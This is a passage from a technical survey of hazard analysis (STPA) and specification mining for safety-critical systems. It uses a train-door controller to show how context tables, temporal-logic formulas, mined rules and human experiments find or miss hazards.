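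Three yes-or-no variables give eight contexts: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is aligned with a platform. Each context needs two judgements. From here on, "open" means the command to open the doors, not their position.

| Train | Emergency | Aligned | Hazardous to give "open"? | Hazardous to withhold "open"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | No | Yes | No |
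| Moving | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stopped | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Giving the command is hazardous in five contexts and withholding it in two. The door rule, G(moving → ¬open), covers four of these seven entries. The other three need two more formulas:

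G((¬moving ∧ ¬emergency ∧ ¬aligned) → ¬open)

G((¬moving ∧ emergency) → open)

The first of these keeps the doors shut when the train stops on a bridge, unless there is an emergency. The door rule lacked the label "aligned". The hazard analysis supplies it because somebody thought of platforms when listing the hazards.

Under the second formula, the doors open in an emergency wherever the train has stopped, including on the bridge. Thomas judges that a stopped train should open its doors in an emergency, whatever its position. But the list of hazards includes open doors away from a platform, with no exception for emergencies. Read literally, the list makes it hazardous both to give and to withhold the command to open the doors during an emergency on the bridge.

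Thomas has a formal check for such conflicts. Let HP(H, S, CA, C) mean that hazard H results if controller S gives command CA in context C, and let HNP mean the same for withholding it. For every pair of hazards H₁ and H₂, and for every controller, command and context, the analysis must satisfy

HP(H₁, S, CA, C) → ¬HNP(H₂, S, CA, C)

If this fails, no controller can avoid both hazards in that context. Software can detect the conflict, but engineers have to resolve it by changing the design or the requirements. The table has already resolved it in favour of letting people out, with a "No" for opening the doors in an emergency away from a platform. This is sensible if the carriage is on fire and there is a walkway beside the track, but much less so above a river, and the table has no variable that separates the two cases.

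A similar conflict could arise if a fire broke out while the train was moving. Thomas marks opening the doors as hazardous in this case, and assumes in a footnote that passengers can escape into a neighbouring carriage. If they can't, keeping the doors shut is hazardous too. Filling in the table revealed this domain assumption early enough for the designers to provide connecting doors.

In the remaining context, an ordinary stop at a platform, opening the doors and keeping them closed both count as harmless, so a controller that never opens the doors there satisfies all three formulas. Thomas fills this gap with a parallel analysis that identifies the commands the system needs to do its job. This yields the requirement to open the doors when the train is stopped and aligned.

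Each command needs its own table. Because "open" now refers to a command, the door rule no longer forbids a train from leaving with its doors already open. That hazard falls under the "close" command, where Thomas lists it as failing to close the doors before the train moves.

### A person in the doorway

Thomas's analysis of withholding "open" uses a fourth variable, whether someone is in the doorway. Adding it to the table doubles the number of contexts to 16 and the number of judgements to 32. Of the 15 hazardous entries, 14 are the old seven, each with and without a person in the doorway. Only one is new: the train is at a platform, there is no emergency, the doors are closing on someone, and the controller doesn't reopen them. As a formula:

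G((¬moving ∧ ¬emergency ∧ aligned ∧ person) → open)

The smaller table treated this situation as part of an ordinary stop at a platform, where both choices looked harmless. Every row had an answer, and nothing in the table showed that one row combined a safe situation with a dangerous one. Working through all the contexts systematically covers only the variables that the analyst has named.

Further variables are easy to think of, such as which side of the train the platform is on. If it is only on the left, opening the doors on the right drops passengers onto the next track. The words "aligned with a platform" might lead a careful engineer to think of this, but a variable with only the values "aligned" and "not aligned" does not. Thomas writes that the generated list contains every hazardous control action, so engineers only have to delete the harmless ones. This holds only for the variables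 and hazards they started with. *FSTPA-I*, another formal framework for this step, also leaves the engineer to specify the state variables and their possible values.

Engineers can also give the wrong answer for a context that the table does contain. Suppose the train has stopped out of line with the platform, there is no emergency, and the doors are closing on someone. Thomas's context table marks not giving the "open" command as harmless. But as Thomas describes it, the requirement that a software tool generated is to open the doors whenever the train is stopped and they are closing on a person, with no condition about the platform. The table and the requirement therefore conflict for the misaligned train, even though a specialist wrote the example to explain the method.

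Thomas reports that analyses of real spacecraft, air transport and missile defence systems found safety-critical requirements that nobody had considered during normal development. These findings are better evidence of the method's value than the train door example, where the hazards are fairly obvious.

### From table entries to temporal logic

Ten two-valued variables give 1,024 contexts for each command, so people who apply the method to software look for ways to shrink the table. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015) use the example of adaptive cruise control in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*. This system holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when it gets too close to the vehicle ahead. The "accelerate" command had 72 contexts, from three values for distance, three for speed, two for the brake and four for the operating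 mode. They kept 12 contexts that together include every pair of values from different variables at least once, then used rules about when cruise control switches off to reduce these to six.

Keeping every pair can lose a hazard that depends on three values at once. The train doors show how. These four contexts contain every pair of values of the three variables:

- moving, emergency, aligned
- moving, no emergency, not aligned
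- stopped, emergency, not aligned
- stopped, no emergency, aligned

The case of a train stopped on the bridge without an emergency is missing. A different selection of four would have included it, so whether the analyst sees the hazard depends on which selection the algorithm produces.

Abdulkhaleq and colleagues wrote the resulting requirements in LTL, built a model of the controller, and used the model checker NuSMV to check the model against them. Every formula held, which they attribute to having built the model from the same requirements. The run therefore showed that the model agreed with the requirements, but it could not have revealed a hazard missing from both. They also generated 197 distinct test cases, which covered all of the STPA requirements, but this coverage is also measured only against the requirements already listed.

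One of the published formulas changes the meaning of the requirement it translates. The English requirement is that the controller should not accelerate when it has reached the safe distance. The formula for its refined version instead requires the controller to accelerate whenever the distance is *greater* than the safe distance, the car is slower than the driver wants, the brake is off and the system is in cruise mode. A car that accelerates all the time satisfies this formula, even when it is about to hit the vehicle in front, so another formula would have to forbid accelerating when the car is too close.

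Fixed translation rules remove some opportunities for such mistakes. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, give a rule for each type of unsafe control action. They work with PASTA, a code editor extension in which analysts write an STPA, including its context tables, and see it as a diagram. In the formulas below, c means the hazardous context is present and a means the controller sends the command. The table leaves out the extra conditions that two rules place on the first state of a run, and the second formula is a shorter equivalent of the published one.

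| Type | Formula that forbids it |
|---|---|
| Given | G(c → ¬a) |
| Withheld | G((¬c ∧ X c) → X(c U (c ∧ a))) |
| Given too late | G(¬c → X(c → a)) |
| Given too early | G((¬c ∧ X c) → ¬a) |
| Held too long | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬c → ¬a)) |
| Stopped too soon | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬c)) |

The entry for "withheld" can be read in two ways. "Not opening the doors in an emergency is hazardous" could mean that the controller must send "open" at every step of the emergency, or that it must send "open" at least once before the emergency ends. Abdulkhaleq took the first reading, G(c → a), which is also the form of the emergency formula for the train above. Petzold and von Hanxleden later took the second, because the first also forbids commands that come too late or stop too soon, which have their own rules. But the second reading alone allows the controller to leave passengers in a burning carriage for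 an hour, as long as the doors open before the fire is out. To prevent that, the analyst must also mark a late command as hazardous in this context, as Thomas did.

They also found mistakes in the earlier rules. For commands that come too late, Abdulkhaleq's group had proposed

G((c → a) ∧ ¬(c U a))

The first half requires the command a at every step where the context c occurs. But when c and a are both true, c U a is also true, which the second half forbids. The formula therefore fails on every run in which the context occurs, even if the controller responds at once. An engineer would probably notice this quickly, because the model checker would reject every useful design. A formula that is too weak is harder to notice. The new formula for commands given too early checks only the last step before the context begins, so it accepts a controller that sends the command two steps early and withdraws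 it at the next step.

Petzold and von Hanxleden then generate a *safe behaviour model*, a state diagram of the controller built from the formulas. They prove that the model satisfies all the formulas except those for commands given too early. The generation assumes that the analyst has already resolved any contradictions. Because a controller that only avoids unsafe actions may do very little, they add "desired control actions", which state what the controller should eventually do. They acknowledge that the resulting model is not necessarily complete.

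### Finding unsafe actions by robustness analysis

In the methods above, a person still has to judge each context. *FASR* presents a tool that makes the judgement from a model of the system. The tool builds on *robustness analysis*, which measures how far behaviour can depart from what the designers expected before the system breaks a given property. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang) applied the idea to the environment, such as users or networks that behave unexpectedly. Their group's tool Fortis takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a safety property, and computes which deviations the system can tolerate (Zhang, Dardik and colleagues, *Fortis*, 2023).

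Carnegie Mellon University's *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025) describes a tool that checks what happens when a controller departs from its expected commands. If a departure leads to a violation, the tool reports it as an unsafe control action. For a train, the expected behaviour might be to open the doors only after stopping at a platform, and one deviation would be to open them a step earlier, while the train is still moving. To use the tool, an engineer draws the critical parts of the system in SysML, a diagram language common in systems engineering. The tool translates the drawing into the formal language TLA+, runs Fortis on it, classifies the results and returns them to the engineer's modelling program.

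The paper describes the identification as complete, but this must mean complete for the model and safety property that the engineer supplies. If the only property is the door rule, the analysis will find the ways of opening the doors on a moving train but miss the bridge hazard. The tool saves work in the third step of STPA, but the engineer still has to do the first.

The evaluation consists of a case study on the control unit of an aircraft braking system and a study with nine participants, whose experience with STPA, modelling and formal methods varied. Most participants considered the tool useful, and they suggested improvements that would make it suitable for more kinds of systems and analysts. Their opinions are encouraging for a first version, but they don't establish how many unsafe control actions an analyst would miss without the tool.

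### STPA against the aviation standard

Whether STPA finds more than the older methods is an empirical question, and its developers have tried to answer it. ARP 4761 is the established guidance for assessing the safety of civil aircraft, and it contains a worked example, the wheel brakes of an airliner. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, applied STPA to the same brakes and compared the results. Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, summarise the main differences that this work found:

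| | ARP 4761 | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Mostly numerical, such as failure rates | Functional: what the system must or must not do |
| Design advice | Redundancy and monitors | Also ways to remove a hazard altogether |
| Pilots | Outside the system, mainly as people who cope with failures | Part of the system, and a possible source of hazards |
| Software | Left to a separate standard for software development | Analysed like any other component |

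*A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Fabre, 2014), a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, quotes a 2014 MIT report's conclusion that STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process omits, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. For anyone writing a formal specification, the most important difference is in the requirements the two methods produce. An analyst can turn an STPA requirement such as "the controller must not release the brakes during landing" into a formula fairly directly, whereas an ARP 4761 requirement such as a maximum failure rate for the brakes gives the programmer no rule to follow.

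An obvious weakness of the comparison is that STPA's proponents ran it. Leveson created the method, and Thomas formalised it and co-wrote its handbook. They had a strong incentive to work hard on the STPA analysis, and they could read the finished ARP 4761 analysis before starting. The ARP 4761 analysis was also a teaching example from a standard, which need not be as thorough as an aircraft maker's own assessment. Matthew Squair similarly noted on the mailing list that the comparison was between a worked example and a rerun of it. Replying in the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) considered this a standard way to compare methods but was wary of generalising from it. Ladkin still agreed that the industry needed something better than the traditional methods.

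A second comparison avoids part of the problem by using a traditional analysis that others had carried out independently. Abrecht and colleagues, again including Leveson, applied STPA to the system that alerts the crew of a Black Hawk helicopter to faults. They found the same causes of hazards as the traditional analysis, plus some that involved design flaws, human behaviour and interactions between components. The aircraft has more than 200 alerts, but limited resources kept the team to those for two subsystems.

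Leveson and Thomas go much further in the handbook, writing that in all the many comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause those methods found and many more, at lower cost, and that it can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development. The aircraft comparisons support the claim about software and human behaviour reasonably well, because the older methods cover these so little. The comparisons cannot show how many hazards *both* methods missed. A controlled experiment with students, described in a later section, at least removes the advantage STPA gets when its inventors do the analysis.

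*An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems* (Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi, 2026) combines STPA with fault trees and the functional hazard assessment used in aircraft certification. The combination makes sense because either a broken sensor or a wrong requirement can cause a crash.

STPA's results also depend on how well people apply it. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project that spent several years applying STPA to an information system where errors would have serious consequences. The engineers were experienced and highly educated, but the project was not producing the expected results. Auditors compared the project's hazards, control structures, unsafe control actions and scenarios with SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that defines the steps and outputs of an STPA, and found clear gaps. The audit happened partly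 by luck and partly because an influential insider who knew STPA pushed for it.

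## Inferring specifications from recorded behaviour

STPA depends on people who can name the losses and the relevant variables. *Specification mining* uses software to infer candidate rules from an existing system's code or recorded traces, and an auditor can compare these rules with the written specification. A working system often follows rules that nobody wrote down. For example, an old train door controller might never open the doors between stations even though the written specification doesn't forbid it, and engineers who build a replacement from that specification could leave the rule out. Language models can also draft specifications from text or code, but the methods below work on recorded behaviour.

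### How the main algorithms work

**Templates for values.** Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe a tool that records a program's variables while its tests run and checks them against templates such as "x is constant", "x lies between a and b", "x is at most y" and "y = ax + b". A single counterexample eliminates a candidate property. Daikon also discards candidates that could easily have arisen by chance, relate unconnected variables, or follow from other properties it reports. If the doors never opened above 0.4 km/h in the tests, Daikon might report "speed ≤ 0.4" for the point in the program where they open. This limit comes from the tests, so further tests might raise it.

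Other tools look for patterns in the order of events. *AutoFlows++* (2026), a paper on mining message flows inside computer chips, summarises two of them. Perracotta looks for recurring constraints on order, such as opening a file before reading it. Synoptic mines temporal rules and then builds a finite-state model (a diagram of states and the steps between them) that agrees with the traces. Texada, the tool presented in *General LTL Specification Mining* by Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, lets the user choose any LTL template. Given G(x → XF y) and a log of login events, it finds G(guest login → XF authorized), meaning that an authorisation eventually follows every guest login. Many such tools filter their results by *support*, the number of times a rule's trigger occurred, and *confidence*, the share of those occasions on which the rule held.

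**Constraint solving.** *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) does without templates. The user supplies positive traces, which the formula must accept, and negative traces, which it must reject. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of constraints, then searches for the formula:

1. Fix a size n, counted in distinct subformulas. The door rule, G(moving → ¬open), has five: moving, open, ¬open, moving → ¬open, and the whole formula.
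2. For each of the n parts, introduce variables that record which label or operator stands there and which smaller parts it applies to.
3. For each part, trace and position, introduce a variable that records whether the part is true there. Add constraints that give each operator its meaning, for example that X p is true at one position exactly when p is true at the next.
4. Require the whole formula to be true at the start of every positive trace and false at the start of every negative one.
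5. If the solver finds no solution, increase n by one and start again.

The first solution is therefore a smallest formula that separates the two sets. Finding it can take a very long time. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of examples is NP-hard, and *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) studies the same question for LTL.

**Tightening numbers.** Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, worked with engine models at Toyota, in an industry where they had met requirements as vague as "better fuel-efficiency" and "resistance to turbulence". Their method starts from an STL template with unknown numbers, such as

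G(speed ≤ a) ∧ G(rpm ≤ b)

Software finds the tightest values of a and b for which all simulated runs so far satisfy the formula. A *falsifier*, an optimisation program, then searches for an input to the model that makes it violate the formula. If it finds one, the software adds the new run to the others and loosens a and b. The loop ends when the falsifier finds no such input, which is good evidence for the formula but not proof. Trying m values for each of n unknowns would take mⁿ checks. Binary search avoids most of these checks when raising an unknown's value can only make the formula easier to satisfy, or can only make it harder.

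In a model of an automatic transmission, simulation refuted the requirement that the car never exceeds 120 mph and the engine never exceeds 4,500 rpm. Mining shows which limits the model stays within, and an engineer has to decide whether those limits are acceptable. Jin and colleagues also used mining to search for bugs. To look for unwanted oscillations, for example, they would try to mine the requirement that a signal settles within some time. Each round pushes the falsifier towards behaviour that earlier runs did not cover. They found a bug in a prototype controller for a diesel engine's air supply, and a designer confirmed it.

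### Five runs of a door controller

A small example shows what a miner can and cannot conclude. Suppose the labels are "moving", "open", "platform" (the train is aligned with one) and "button" (a passenger is pressing the door button), and that someone has recorded five harmless runs:

| Run | Trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | {platform}, {platform, open}, {platform}, {moving} |
| 2 | {platform, button}, {platform, open}, {platform}, {moving} |
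| 3 | {moving}, {moving, platform}, {platform}, {platform, open}, {platform} |
| 4 | {moving}, {platform, button}, {platform, open}, {platform} |
| 5 | {platform}, {platform, open}, {platform, open}, {platform} |

The template G(x → y), where x and y are labels or negated labels, gives 24 different formulas, each of which forbids one combination of two labels. Eighteen of them fail on at least one run. The table lists the six that hold on every run and one such formula from the template G(x → X y).

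| Formula | Times the trigger occurred | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| G(moving → ¬open) | 5 | A real rule |
| G(open → platform) | 6 | The missing rule about the bridge, but untested |
| G(¬moving → platform) | 16 | Accident: no train stopped between stations |
| G(moving → ¬button) | 5 | Accident: nobody pressed the button on a moving train |
| G(open → ¬button) | 6 | Accident: nobody pressed it while the doors were open |
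| G(button → platform) | 2 | Accident: nobody pressed it away from a platform |
| G(button → X open) | 2 | Accident, and dangerous as a requirement |

The formula with the most support holds only by accident. A threshold of five occurrences would remove the last two formulas but keep three accidental ones. Support also depends on how a formula is written. G(¬platform → moving) means the same as the third formula, but its trigger occurred only four times.

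G(open → platform) would supply the omitted requirement, because it would keep the doors shut above the river. However, it follows from the first and third formulas. If the doors are open, the train is standing still, and every train that stood still in the recorded runs was at a platform. A controller that ignores platforms could therefore have produced all five runs. A filter that removes implied formulas, as Daikon's does, might also delete the one line that would have made an auditor think of the bridge.

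One more recorded run could settle part of this. If the train stops on the bridge with its doors shut, the third formula fails and the second no longer follows from the others. If the doors open there and nobody falls out, both formulas fail, and the miner discards them even though one is needed to protect passengers.

Adding a harmful run helps less than one might expect. Suppose a train leaves with its doors open:

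{platform}, {platform, open}, {moving, open}, {moving}

The door rule accepts the five good runs and rejects this one, but so does XX platform ("the train is at a platform in the third state"). That formula has three parts and the door rule has five, so a solver searching for the smallest formula will not return the door rule. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) lets the user restrict the formula's form, for example by requiring a G at the front. The smallest answer is then G(open → platform), which has four parts. This rule is sensible, but it still allows the doors to open while the train is moving along a platform.

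### What harmless runs leave open

Records of safety-critical systems consist almost entirely of harmless runs. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that collecting negative examples from medical devices or self-driving cars could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. If no recorded train opened its doors on a bridge, a rule may forbid it, or it may just not have happened yet. Even the formula "true", which permits everything, fits every set of positive examples.

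E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this problem can defeat any learning method. Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short version of the proof. A *language* is a set of finite sequences, which here are runs of a train. The learner receives runs from one language, in any order and with repetitions, so that every run in the language eventually appears. After each run it guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes again. Gold's theorem covers any class that contains an endless chain of growing languages

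L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …

together with their union, L∞. No learner succeeds on every language in such a class.

For the train, let Lₙ contain all runs with fewer than n door openings on the bridge, so that L₁ forbids them and L∞ allows any number. Suppose the learner receives runs from L₁ until it settles on L₁, then runs from L₂ until it settles on L₂, and so on. If it ever settles on L∞, it has seen only runs from some smaller Lₙ, and all later runs can come from Lₙ too, which makes its guess wrong. It also fails if it gets stuck on some other wrong language. Otherwise, it changes its guess forever and never settles on L∞, although L∞ contains every run it has received. Johnson stresses that the theorem applies to every learner, whatever its memory, biases or strategy.

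An auditor who only wants to know whether bridge openings are forbidden or allowed has an easier problem, because the two languages L₁ and L∞ do not form an endless chain. A learner can guess "forbidden" until it sees a bridge opening and then switch to "allowed", and it will end up with the right language in either case. But while it guesses "forbidden", it can never rule out a later opening. Only a train with open doors above a river would correct a wrong guess, and that would show that the controller allows such openings but not whether it should.

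Negative examples change the theory considerably. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, recount that Gold also studied learners who receive every possible sequence, labelled by whether it belongs to the language. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin later showed that finite automata can be learned from complete sets of labelled examples. For a train, negative examples can come from accidents, simulations, or a person who judges invented runs. That person has to recognise the hazard, but doesn't have to think of it unprompted.

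### Preferring the strictest short formula

Without negative examples, a miner needs another way to rule out the formula "true", which accepts every run. Roy and colleagues adopt an idea that Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed for automata. The formula must accept all the examples and have at most n distinct parts, and no other formula that meets these conditions may be strictly more restrictive. The size limit prevents the miner from listing the recorded runs as the only ones allowed, and the last condition rules out "true".

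The algorithm starts with the formula "true" and uses a SAT solver to look for another short formula that accepts the examples but rejects some run the current one allows. If the new formula allows no run that the current one rejects, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the algorithm constructs an artificial negative example to guide the search. It stops when the solver finds no further candidate. Roy and colleagues report that this method was on average three times as fast as relying on artificial negative examples alone. Several equally strict formulas may exist, and the algorithm returns one of them.

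Gold's theorem still applies under minimality, which replaces the missing evidence with the assumption that whatever has not happened is forbidden, as far as a short formula can forbid it. The choice of n then affects the result for reasons unrelated to safety. With n = 4, the miner can express "every stopped train is at a platform", as G(moving ∨ platform), but not the door rule, which needs five parts.

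Roy and colleagues describe some methods for learning from demonstrations that make different assumptions. One group of methods assumes that the demonstrator minimises a cost, so if a driver passes up a quicker way to let passengers out, a rule probably forbids it. Kasenberg and Scheutz compared demonstrations with random runs of a model of the system. If random runs often open the doors on the bridge and drivers never do, the difference is evidence of a rule against it. Both approaches can learn from what demonstrators did not do, provided that the demonstrators had the opportunity to do it and followed good rules.

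### How many alarms are real bugs

The largest test of mined rules in this area covers the API of Java's standard library. Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs during Runtime*, monitored 199 specifications while running the tests of 200 open-source projects. Researchers had written 182 of these specifications by hand from the library's documentation, and a mining tool had inferred the other 17 from large traces. At least two people inspected most of the violations, and the team sent the apparent bugs to the projects' developers, usually with a proposed fix.

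| | Written by hand | Mined |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| True bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| Too hard to classify | 12 | 10 |
| False-alarm rate | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Specifications that led to a bug | 11 | 3 |

The 114 violations that revealed true bugs came from 97 distinct bugs. The team reported 95 of these, and developers accepted 76 and rejected three. Mined specifications revealed four bugs, three of which the handwritten specifications had also found. The fourth was code that removed the first element of a list without checking whether the list was empty. Inspecting the violations and preparing the reports took more than 1,200 hours.

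Legunsen and colleagues had already narrowed the mined specifications from 223 to 17. They discarded those that were too large to understand, concerned libraries that few of the projects used, or required an order between unrelated operations. They attribute such defects partly to overfitting, where a miner turns peculiarities of its sample into rules.

Many false alarms came from rules that allow only one of several safe practices. A well-known handwritten rule requires a program to call "hasNext" before it asks an iterator for the next element of a collection. But a program can also make sure that an element exists by, for example, checking that the list isn't empty. Of the 154 violations the team could classify, 150 were false alarms. One of the mined specifications was very similar to this rule and had a false-alarm rate of 98 per cent.

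The team later monitored 161 handwritten specifications on 18 larger and better-maintained projects and inspected all 742 violations. Around 86 per cent were false alarms, so handwritten specifications performed poorly on both sets of projects. There is much less evidence about mined specifications, since all 17 came from one research group. Of the earlier mining papers that Legunsen and colleagues surveyed, seven reported false-alarm rates, which ranged from 0 to 73.9 per cent, and only two reported confirming bugs with developers. The higher rates in the new study may partly reflect its larger and more varied set of projects.

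The study shows how much work an auditor should expect. Reading 17 candidate rules takes an afternoon, but finding out whether each rule matters may require looking at hundreds of violations. The study doesn't measure how many missing rules a miner can recover, because false alarms come from rules that are too strict, while a missing rule makes a specification too permissive.

### Assumptions, timing and missing labels

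Mining can also recover domain assumptions. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) presents a method that looks for an STL description of the inputs under which a system's outputs meet its requirement. Applied to the sliding train, such a method could compare simulated runs in which the doors behaved safely with runs in which they did not, and show that the safe runs had enough grip between wheel and rail. This would expose the false assumption, but only if the engineers had varied the grip in the simulation.

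*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) mines specifications in the assume-guarantee fragment that controller synthesis uses. Its program, GR1MINE, tries simple formulas before complicated ones and returns the first that separates positive from negative traces. Such a specification might accept a good run only because the assumption failed there, so an engineer should check the assumption separately before using the result.

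Two other papers deal with facts that ordinary labels leave out. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) considers good and bad runs that have the same labels in the same order and differ only in their delays. The method adds labels until these runs differ, then discards the times and passes the traces to an ordinary LTL learner. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) works on variables of any type and also infers functions that describe how the data change. For a train, this could mean learning from the recorded speed instead of a label whose threshold someone chose in advance.

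An auditor can make the same comparison without mining. If a harmful run and a harmless run have identical labels and timing, like the bridge and platform stops under the original two labels, then a label is missing. No learner can infer that label from the recorded data, because nobody recorded what distinguished the two runs.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) extends the SAT approach to uncertain demonstrations. This handles uncertainty about what a demonstrator did, but doesn't establish whether the demonstrator was right to do it. *Logic Mining from Process Logs* (2025) mines a model of a workflow, generates a logical specification from the model, and analyses the specification with theorem provers. A prover can detect contradictions among the mined rules, but a bad practice that everyone follows consistently produces none.

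### Comparing mined rules with written ones

*A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* (Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli, 2025) reviews 110 papers and describes comparing mined rules with the original specification as one of the main uses of mining. If a written rule is missing from the mined ones, the developers may not have implemented it. An unexpected mined rule may reveal a design error or malicious code. Both are faults in the system. To find faults in the specification, the auditor takes each mined rule that has no written counterpart and asks whether anyone would be hurt if the system broke it.

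Specification mining works best when the existing system is safer than its specification. Suppose the old door controller contains an interlock, added after some forgotten incident, that keeps the doors shut between stations. If the log records whether the train is at a platform and includes stops on the bridge where passengers pressed the button, the miner can report G(open → platform) with real evidence. The auditor then finds no written rule that matches it and adds one before a contractor replaces the controller. Jin and colleagues recommend using mining on old code like this, which often only its original developers understand.

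Without the interlock, the result depends on how often the system misbehaved. If two out of a hundred recorded openings happened away from a platform, a miner with a 95 per cent confidence threshold still reports the rule that openings happen only at platforms, and the auditor can investigate the two exceptions. A miner that allows no exceptions drops the rule. If a third of the openings were away from a platform, because drivers had become used to it, both miners drop the rule. Comparing the mined rules with the specification then doesn't reveal the hazard, and the auditor may be reassured by the agreement between specification and behaviour.

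Mined obligations carry a greater risk than mined prohibitions because they can require a system to repeat unsafe behaviour. An unnecessary prohibition usually causes false alarms or blocks something useful, which people notice. G(guest login → XF authorized) may describe a deliberate policy of letting guests in or a security hole, and the log is the same in both cases. The door controller's G(button → X open) came from two button presses on trains standing at platforms. A shield that enforced it would open the doors above the river whenever a passenger pressed the button, even if the original controller had a check against this that none of the five runs triggered.

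## Experiments with people who look for hazards and check formulas

Every method described so far leaves some of the work to people, such as naming the hazards in STPA or judging the candidate rules in specification mining. An audit can therefore fail because nobody thinks of a hazard, or because somebody reads a formula and wrongly concludes that it rules the hazard out. Researchers have run experiments on both steps, mostly with students and volunteers.

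### Three ways of finding hazards

STPA's inventors ran the comparison with the aviation standard themselves. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) instead recruited 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis. The students used fault trees, FMEA and STPA to analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

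The students worked in three random groups of seven. Each group used every method once and analysed every system once. Group A, for example, applied STPA to the doors, FMEA to the brakes and fault trees to collision avoidance. For each task, a group had two hours of training, then two hours to write a joint list of software safety requirements.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner defined a method's *recall* as the number of requirements found with it, divided by the total found with all three methods. *Coverage* is the same ratio for types of requirement, such as those dealing with a missing input or a wrong output. The averages over the three systems were:

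| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Coverage | 40.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA was more effective than the other two methods and took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. The students' ratings of how easy the methods were to use and understand did not differ significantly. The abstract reports no significant difference in applicability either, but the paper's own test shows that students rated STPA as more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003).

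The three recall figures add up to exactly 100 per cent. Either no two methods led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe for train doors, or the total counts a requirement once for each method that found it. In the second case, "recall" is a method's share of the combined output, not the proportion of real hazards the students found. If every group missed the hazard of a train opening its doors on the side away from the platform, none of the figures would change. The count also gives a trivial requirement the same weight as one that prevents a death.

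The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with a longer limit. Even with that limit, STPA's average share was 36 per cent larger than FMEA's, and STPA took 23 per cent more time.

The comparison is based on nine lists, three for each method, and only one group applied STPA to the train doors. The experimenters also weren't entirely neutral, since both worked with Leveson on the cruise-control analysis published the same year. They took some of their requirement types from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which probably suits STPA better than fault trees. The result is still useful because the students had no stake in STPA and found more requirements with it after only two hours of training.

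Abdulkhaleq and Wagner planned further experiments with safety analysts in industry. They mention an earlier experiment by Jung and colleagues that included eleven industry experts, but it compared two kinds of fault tree.

### Reading and writing temporal logic

Once someone has named a hazard, someone has to write a formula that forbids it, and another person may have to check that formula. Two computer scientists at Brown University became worried about this step at a talk on robot planning, where the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) then reported tests of students and researchers on small formulas about a panel of coloured lights or a toy locomotive. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues)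 continued the work and reported five more surveys.

The table gives the share of wrong answers when people translated a formula into English (reading) or an English sentence into a formula (writing). The questions varied between surveys, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Respondents | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
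| 11 logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students of a course on autonomous agents, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students of the same course, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a temporal-logic symposium and their research groups | 20% | 34% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them in all eight groups. Even the symposium group, which included leading researchers, got a third of its formulas wrong, although many of its members answered in a 15-minute slot and may have rushed.

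The most common writing error in the 2022 study was leaving out a G. Suppose the train doors must stay unlocked once a fire alarm has sounded. The correct formula is G(alarm → G unlocked). Without the inner G, it becomes G(alarm → unlocked), and the doors may lock again as soon as the alarm stops.

These wrong answers come from the later surveys:

| Requirement | Wrong answer | What the formula requires |
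|---|---|---|
| Red is on exactly once | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | Red comes on at least once and at some point goes off for good |
| Red is never on three states in a row | G ¬XXX red | Red is off from the fourth state onwards |
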